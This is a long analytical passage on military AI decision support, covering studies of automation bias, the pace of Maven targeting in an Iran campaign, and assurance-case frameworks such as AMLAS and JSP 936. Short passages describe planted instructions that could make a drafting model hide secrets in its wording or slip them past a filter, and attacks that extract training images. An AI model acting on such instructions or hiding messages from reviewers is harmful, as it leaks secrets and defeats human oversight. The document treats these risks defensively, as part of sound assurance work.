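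The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues looked at good and bad advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. On the easier images, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rates cover all trials, but only about half contained wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated risk of switching to a wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for factors such as skill at the task and knowledge of AI.

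They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. They counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is roughly every easy trial in which a cadet received AI advice, so the count appears to include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and kept it.

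The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but it does not prove that military training was the cause, because the surveys took place three years apart and people who choose a military career may differ in other ways. The experiment also did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert, as officers would if they missed a launcher that the model had not flagged.

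A larger experiment found no sign of automation bias. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of the study, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the researchers, explains that participants approved strikes less readily if AI, and not a human intelligence officer, had supplied the information, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference. But they may have trusted the human officers too much, and a greater willingness to approve AI recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are right.

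Sometimes people ignore the AI altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short videos each and asked them to shoot only at people with hostile intent. Some videos carried AI labels that identified, correctly or incorrectly, what a person was holding. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. However, the cadets could see the person for themselves, and an officer looking at a blurred shape under trees may depend much more on the label.

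Fatigue affects how well people judge their own decisions. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues kept US military personnel awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats on the seabed, and analysed results from 36 of them. In three of four sessions, software highlighted possible targets. Detection stayed stable across those sessions, but tired operators became worse at telling their correct answers from their mistakes, and trusted the software less. It is unclear whether the software protected them from the effects of fatigue, because the only session without it took place while they were alert. At the headquarters, an officer's confidence may be a less reliable sign that a decision is correct at the end of a night shift.

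People rely too much on automated aids in some cases and too little in others. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance across many fields. However, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same is true of officers using the image model, improving the model could make them less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

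The headquarters would have to measure this with its own officers, for example by mixing false flags into their normal work without telling them which ones are false. To show with 95% confidence that officers approve fewer than one in 380 false flags, it would need to plant about 1,140 and see none approved. Some of the planted flags should contain outdated labels, because otherwise the test would measure only how well officers spot lorries.

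### The pace of the Iran campaign

Central Command used Maven to generate about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Katrina Manson's book gives a figure of 5,000 in a single day, or one every 17 seconds.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many teams can work at once. If 50 teams had shared the 1,000 targets and worked for 24 hours, each would have had 72 minutes per target, or about 14 minutes at 5,000 targets a day. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, how long they took, what information they saw or how many recommendations they rejected.

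Some of the review may also have happened before the war, because military lawyers scrutinised the long-standing list of fixed sites. But Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which credits The Washington Post, reports that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, each with a large amount of intelligence, some of it several years old. Reviewers may therefore have been short of time even if the first day's pace was manageable.

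Critics worry that review became a formality. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that people are "just relying on what the machine is telling them". In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely did what their designers intended but that people might be unable to keep up. Both concerns are plausible, but the rejection rate alone would not settle them, because a low rate could mean either that the recommendations were excellent or that reviewers barely looked at them. Planting errors in the recommendations and checking whether reviewers catch them could help distinguish the two.

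AI also saved time where delay was dangerous. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the general who heads Air Force special operations. A false warning might make a pilot turn away unnecessarily, but that usually does much less harm than a wrong strike. The military can therefore speed up such warnings without giving reviewers less time to check targets.

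Careful review of each target also does not settle how many targets to attack. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that might produce 50 a day. In the past, armies left many lawful targets alone because their capacity was limited. Officers who check each strike separately could approve all 50 correctly and still cause far more destruction than before.

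### Using more AI to check the intelligence

After the Minab strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes software that reassesses the underlying intelligence, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing targets before a strike.

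Public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it can expose mistakes that the military's databases share. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated labels, and a check against public information catches eight of them while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. Analysts would receive a manageable 58 or so alerts. Two bad targets would remain among the 942 that passed, or about 0.2%. That is a fifth of the original 1%, but still twice the limit implied by a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1.

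The alerts help only if people act on them, and officials reportedly ignored earlier warnings about old intelligence. Analysts may also come to rely on the check too much and treat the absence of an alert as proof that a target is military. An enemy could exploit the public sources, for example by listing a missile depot online as a clinic, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic decision.

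Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst finds a wrong label but nobody updates the original entry, another system may use the wrong label the next day. No published results show whether the changes have reduced mistakes, and Shabibi's study of Somalia cannot show this because it covers much older software that did a different job. The Pentagon could run the new check on its old target lists and publish how many known errors it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

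### What a release officer can catch

When passages may be sensitive, the deferral rule sends almost all of them to a person. Suppose disclosing a sensitive passage counts as a loss of 200, withholding a harmless one as a loss of 1, and having a person review a passage without error as a loss of 0.05. The system should then defer whenever the chance that a passage is sensitive is between 0.025% and 95%. If there are 200 passages a day and each takes a minute to review, one officer could read them all in less than three and a half hours.

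A careful reviewing officer can catch a wrong recipient, a missing marking, the name of a source or the exact time of a satellite pass. But the officer has to know that the information is secret. An officer who has never heard of the satellite timetable will not recognise it in a summary, but clearing the officer for everything the model reads adds another person who could leak it. If the officer relies on the same document labels as the software, both will miss a mislabelled report.

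Other problems do not show in the text. The officer also needs the record of earlier releases to notice a secret that emerges only when many are combined. Hidden instructions could make the model encode a secret in its choice of words, which a person would be unlikely to notice. An attacker who learns about the training data by querying the image model bypasses the release officer.

Omissions are also hard to see. If the draft leaves out a launcher near B's brigade, nothing in the text shows that it is missing, so the officer would depend on software that compares the launcher lists.

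Few leaks are discovered, so release officers learn little from experience. Supervisors can plant invented secrets in draft summaries and measure how many the officers catch, as long as they remove any the officers miss before the summaries leave the headquarters.

The system also needs a rule for when no officer is available. Before a strike, it should usually wait. For a warning to B's brigade, waiting could leave soldiers within range of a launcher, so the headquarters should set a time limit after which a second officer takes over or the system sends a preapproved version of the warning with only a rough location.

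## Joining the evidence into an assurance case

An assurance case is the argument that test results justify relying on a system for one stated use. The detection rates for the headquarters' system come from particular images, the leak rates from particular attacks and the human review figures from particular officers. A test report on the system could therefore run to hundreds of pages and still leave commanders unsure whether to switch it on.

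### Claims, context, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the image model finds at least 85% of launchers". The context gives the conditions in which the team expects the claim to hold, such as open desert in summer. The evidence might be a field trial in which the model found 190 of 200 launchers.

The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Here, the argument would be that the 200 launchers resemble those the enemy will deploy, that the testers labelled them correctly, and that the headquarters is using the same model they tested. If any of this is wrong, the 190 successes do little to support the claim.

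A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of an assurance case. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as when analysts discover that the model missed six launchers last week. Others discredit the evidence, as when the developers had seen the trial images beforehand. A defeater can also leave the evidence intact but break its link to the claim. For example, a trial may have been flawless but used last year's camouflage nets, so its results may not apply to the nets now in use.

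*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one top claim for every defence AI system: within its defined scope, the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A system that flagged and released nothing would not satisfy this claim, because it would not achieve its intended outcomes.

### A case for the headquarters

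Nobody can test that claim until the team fills in the scope, the outcomes and the risks. For the headquarters, it might become:

> Version 4 of the system keeps all four errors within the limits commanders have approved over open desert in summer for the next 100 days, provided officers together have at least 20 hours a day to review flags.

"Version 4" covers both models, the thresholds, the filters and the access rules. Officers need about 20 hours to review a typical day's flags, so if half of them leave, the claim no longer holds, even though the software has not changed.

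Suppose the team has gathered this evidence:

| Claim about version 4 | Evidence | Strength | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action: officers approve at most one false flag in 100 days | They approved none of 1,140 planted false flags | Weak | Real false flags come from outdated database entries, which the planted ones lacked |
| Wrong inaction: the model finds 85% of launchers in the open | It found 190 of 200 | Strong | The enemy deploys a new type of launcher |
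| Wrong inaction: it finds 85% of launchers under nets | It found 18 of 20 | Weak | The enemy changes its nets |
| Wrong disclosure: the filter releases fewer than one in 1,000 sensitive passages | It released none of 3,000 | Strong for ordinary text, weak under attack | Planted instructions get a secret past the filter |
| Wrong disclosure: attackers can identify at most 1% of the training images | The best attack so far identified 0.5% | Strong for known attacks only | Somebody invents a better attack |
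| Wrong disclosure: partners cannot work out a secret from permitted messages | None | Missing | An analyst reconstructs the satellite timetable |
| Wrong withholding: urgent warnings reach the right partner within ten minutes | None | Missing | A partner's troops come under fire from a launcher the headquarters knew about |
| Conflict: the protections do not undermine one another | Testers ran every test on version 4, but never used leaked information to design camouflage | Weak | An image reconstructed from the model helps the enemy hide launchers |

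The evidence for the first claim is much weaker than it looks. The model raises about 100 false flags a day, or 10,000 in 100 days, so officers can meet the limit only if they wrongly approve no more than one in 10,000. The planted flags show with 95% confidence only that officers wrongly approve fewer than one in 380, which could mean up to about 26 wrong approvals in 100 days. Showing that officers meet the limit using planted flags alone would take about 30,000 of them, with none approved.

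A fresh image from a different sensor could also close the gap, if that check stopped at least 96% of the false flags that officers had approved. Testers would have to measure this rate on those approved flags, because a good decoy may fool both the officer and the second sensor. Until they do, the evidence supports only the claim that the system can choose which objects officers look at, not that a flag and one officer's approval are enough to justify a strike.

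The trials with camouflaged launchers also give weaker evidence than their 90% success rate suggests. Finding 18 of 20 shows with 95% confidence only that the model finds more than about 72%. More trials would reduce this uncertainty, but not doubts about the context. If analysts see a 20% chance that the enemy will change its nets within 100 days, even unlimited trials with today's nets would leave commanders at most 80% sure of the claim, unless they also had evidence about other nets.

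The top claim holds only if every claim in the table does, so strong evidence in one row cannot make up for missing evidence in another. On this evidence, commanders should reject the case as written. Two of the gaps concern messages to partners, but if commanders approved the system without releases to partners, no partner would get any warning from it. Commanders would then have to show that the older way of sending warnings still worked.

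### The Pentagon's three phases

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that support it, divide the work into three phases.

The first step is to prepare for assurance. The team describes the mission, the system, its users and foreseeable misuse, and divides the top claim into smaller ones. It also decides what kinds of evidence it needs, who will review the case and how to monitor the system later. Deciding this early helps because a team that writes down "85% under nets" before the trial will find it harder to accept 72% afterwards.

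In the second phase, the team establishes assurance by repeating a cycle of planning an assessment, carrying it out, analysing the results, making improvements and checking that they worked. Reviewers examine the case, and the cycle continues until the people responsible accept the top claim. At the headquarters, the team would find the gap in the evidence about officers in the first round and might test the extra sensor in the second.

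The third phase, maintaining assurance, lasts as long as the system is in use. The team monitors performance, collects operators' complaints, controls which version runs where, investigates incidents and reassesses the system. Any of these activities can send the system back to an earlier phase.

The framework's main strength is that it brings safety, security, legal and performance evidence into one argument. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look only for familiar software flaws, and a safety board checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, and neither discovers that a doctored input can make it move dangerously. Testing leakage and camouflage separately could leave a similar gap at the headquarters.

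However, the framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or performance, and it leaves each organisation to choose its methods and divide responsibilities. A careless team could complete every step and still accept a poor case. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply the framework.

### AMLAS and the missing link to the code

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives more detail for a single machine-learning component. It has six stages, and each produces both evidence and part of the argument:

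1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements of the wider system that it must help to meet.
2. Turn those into measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Specify the data, collect it and justify its suitability.
4. Train the model, and record the reasons for the main design choices.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Integrate it into the wider system, test it there and plan for its errors in use.

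These stages help to restore the link between requirements and implementation, which machine learning breaks. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 explains that in conventional software, engineers trace each requirement down to detailed instructions, code and tests. An image model has no line of code that defines a launcher under trees, so JSP 936 requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data together meet the intent of the requirement.

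Under both AMLAS and JSP 936, data should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness and balance can conflict, because a data set with equal numbers of launchers and other objects does not reflect their real proportions. If the team trains the model on such a data set, the assurance case must also show that engineers corrected the model's scores for those proportions.

AMLAS is a safety method, so a team could complete all six stages with a model that leaks its training images. The headquarters could add a limit on leakage at the second stage and apply it in the remaining stages. That would not help with a commercial language model, because the headquarters cannot carry out the third and fourth stages on a model that another organisation has already trained.

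### Putting JSP 936 into practice

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. These include evidence management, human interaction with AI, ethics, and judging whether the evidence and the argument are adequate. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. Because they reviewed the directive's requirements, their findings indicate where teams are likely to struggle but not how often.

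JSP 936 requires confidence in proportion to the risk, but two competent assessors could still disagree about whether 18 launchers out of 20, as in the headquarters' table, is adequate. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports the same problem with industrial machinery. Different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict on a case, but objective criteria were hard to find and the guidelines for structuring cases differed.

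Eight months before the review, the Ministry of Defence published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises statements from the senior officers responsible for AI in its various organisations. In it, the ministry concedes much of what Cockburn and Farrow later found. It says the work is at a "formative stage" and admits that it has not finished turning the policy into guidance for particular uses. The biggest challenge across all the statements was a shortage of qualified people.

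The report describes governance more favourably, as proportionate to the amount of AI each organisation uses, and notes that teams and suppliers welcome the policy's flexibility. These are the organisations' assessments of themselves, and the report does not state how many systems passed or failed a review. The senior officers are also not responsible for assuring individual systems, so their statements could all be satisfactory even if the assurance case for one system was poor.

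Interviews by outside researchers support the less flattering parts. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people from government and industry for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. Those who knew defence described "pockets of excellence" in testing generally but called AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". One said colleagues saw assurance as standing still instead of running towards delivery. An interviewee from the intelligence agencies, which adopted AI earlier and built up their own experts, thought AI assurance was generally done well there. This suggests that skilled staff matter at least as much as the wording of a directive.

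The cover note to JSP 936 calls the policy an "ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. But the policy also recognises "assurance risk", the risk that the assurance process cannot settle the question, and forbids adopting AI where that risk is too great. A headquarters with no evidence about wrong withholding could cite the cover note to justify proceeding, even though the rule on assurance risk could also justify stopping.

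### When the supplier holds the evidence

A company that sells the headquarters a drafting model knows what data it trained the model on, which tests the model failed and how the company changed the model as a result, but the headquarters may learn only what the company chooses to publish.

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, proposes that supplier and customer fill in a "system card" together. The card covers the mission, legal compliance, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics, and once completed it serves as the assurance case. Guidance would explain what counts as good evidence, training would prepare officials to judge it, and contracts would require suppliers to disclose more.

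Such a card may lack the information that matters most. Powell and Oswald report that the origin of training data has been called the "biggest issue" with bought-in AI, and that concerns about copyright and intellectual property keep suppliers from fully disclosing it. Large suppliers also have considerable bargaining power. A blank on the card should therefore count as an unresolved doubt, so that a supplier gains nothing by leaving out bad news.

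CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that existing British contract terms cover software and technical data but not training data, model weights or evaluation data. Since April 2026, the Ministry of Defence has sent AI purchases through a three-month fast lane, whereas contracts above £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years. This leaves buyers little time to negotiate access to the data and weights that the standard terms omit. The ministry also tests rival suppliers' models in its AI Model Arena, but CSIS found no defined process for using the results in monitoring after purchase.

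Independent assessors could examine material that a supplier would not show its customer. Karner and colleagues found that skills gaps, unclear guidance and a lack of long-term funding restrict the supply of such services, while confusion about which services are available and slow procurement restrict demand. Few firms can work with classified data, which limits supply further. One official wanted the government to set the criteria, outside firms to assess systems against them, and the government to check the result.

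Britain's dependence on American technology makes the problem more pressing. techUK's opinion piece *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026) argues that sovereignty depends partly on being able to verify independently what a system does, wherever its servers are. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and reports that some in Westminster worry about an American "kill switch". Accuracy tests would not show whether a supplier could switch a model off, so the assurance case needs a separate claim about availability.

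In May 2026, the Pentagon went from one to eight advanced-AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks. It can now more easily refuse a company that won't disclose its tests, but it also has more models to assess. If each supplier released a new model every two months, officials would face 48 a year, and each would need an assurance case for every use.

A buyer can rely less on the supplier by basing the argument on code that the buyer owns and can inspect. The headquarters can claim that its own fixed code, outside the drafting model, blocks any message whose label does not match the recipient. It then does not have to claim that the model never tries to leak a secret. This argument works for disclosure if the labels are right, but omitted launchers need a separate claim with its own evidence.

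### What should reopen the case

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies a risk that the team did not anticipate. The case should name these triggers in advance:

| Change | Example | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier updates the drafting model | Releases, resistance to planted instructions, omitted warnings |
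| Data | Engineers retrain the image model on new photographs | Detection, false flags, hidden triggers, leaks from training data, conflict between protections |
| Mission | The headquarters starts watching a town instead of open desert | False flags, human review and the limits themselves, because more civilians are at risk |
| Enemy tactic | Launchers appear under a new kind of net | Detection under nets and the combined attack |
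| People | A new partner joins, or the headquarters loses reviewers | Access rules and accumulated releases, or human review |

If the team has recorded which evidence supports which claim, it can reopen only the parts of the assurance case that a change affects. For example, a new partner does not change how well the model finds launchers, but retraining the image model affects almost every claim about it, because a gain in robustness can come with a loss of secrecy.

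New data can improve a system and also raise doubts about it. Cole and Wilkinson report that an August 2026 agreement lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Training on real images of damaged and camouflaged vehicles could fix weaknesses that staged photographs would not expose. But the images would come from another country's terrain and sensors, so a British team would need evidence about their origin and labels, and about how well they match the places where British forces operate.

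JSP 936 adds new processors and operating systems to the list, and requires teams to monitor whether the system is still in the environment they approved it for. Numerical triggers are harder to ignore than general ones. If the headquarters normally sees up to 100 unfamiliar images a day, the case could require that flagging for strikes stop whenever the daily count passes 300.

The enemy will not announce a new tactic, so the case should also expire on a fixed date, in this example after 100 days. It should state what officers do while the team reviews it. They could go back to an earlier version of the system that still has a valid case, or use the flags only to decide where to point a second sensor. Switching the system off could cause them to miss launchers.

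Automation can make frequent updates easier to handle. *White paper* describes the Evidential Tool Bus, which produces a timestamped assurance record each time engineers patch a system, so that certifiers can see what changed and why. This could keep test results up to date, but rerunning last year's test on an updated model doesn't show that the enemy still uses the same nets.

### Cases written to reach a yes

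The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. She recommended that they look for ways the system could cause harm instead.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly.

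Bias can enter an assurance case without anyone falsifying a result. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, shows that leaving disputed questions out of an evaluation raised the reported accuracy. The same could happen at the headquarters. Suppose a trial included 200 launchers, and the labellers agreed on 160 but disagreed about 40 that were half hidden. If the model found 156 of the agreed launchers and 20 of the disputed ones, its detection rate would be 88%. Dropping the disputed images as unreliable might seem reasonable, but it would raise the rate to 97.5%.

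The usual remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the assurance case. These reviewers need their own budget, access to the system and a superior who loses nothing if the project is late. They could write a counter-case arguing that the system is unacceptable, which commanders would read alongside the original case. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reports that some experts wanted a continuing partnership between assessors and developers. Assessors who work closely with a team learn more about its system but may come to share its assumptions, so a different group should make the final recommendation.

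Coalition partners have good reason to challenge the assurance case, because their troops suffer if a warning goes missing. However, an enemy could learn how to attack the system from a complete list of unanswered doubts. The headquarters may therefore have to withhold parts of the case from its partners, including some that concern them.

The second remedy is to require counter-evidence in the case. For each doubt, the team records who raised it, what would settle it and whether anyone has settled it. The team also keeps the results of failed versions and abandoned tests. The number of resolved doubts is a poor measure of progress, because a team can list dozens of easy ones and leave the doubt about the new nets until last.

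The Nimrod case suggests that neither remedy works if reviewers only skim the document. The headquarters could test reviewers as it tests its officers, by planting errors. If it hid ten serious faults in a draft case and the reviewers found six, commanders would have good reason to think the reviewers had missed some of the real faults too.
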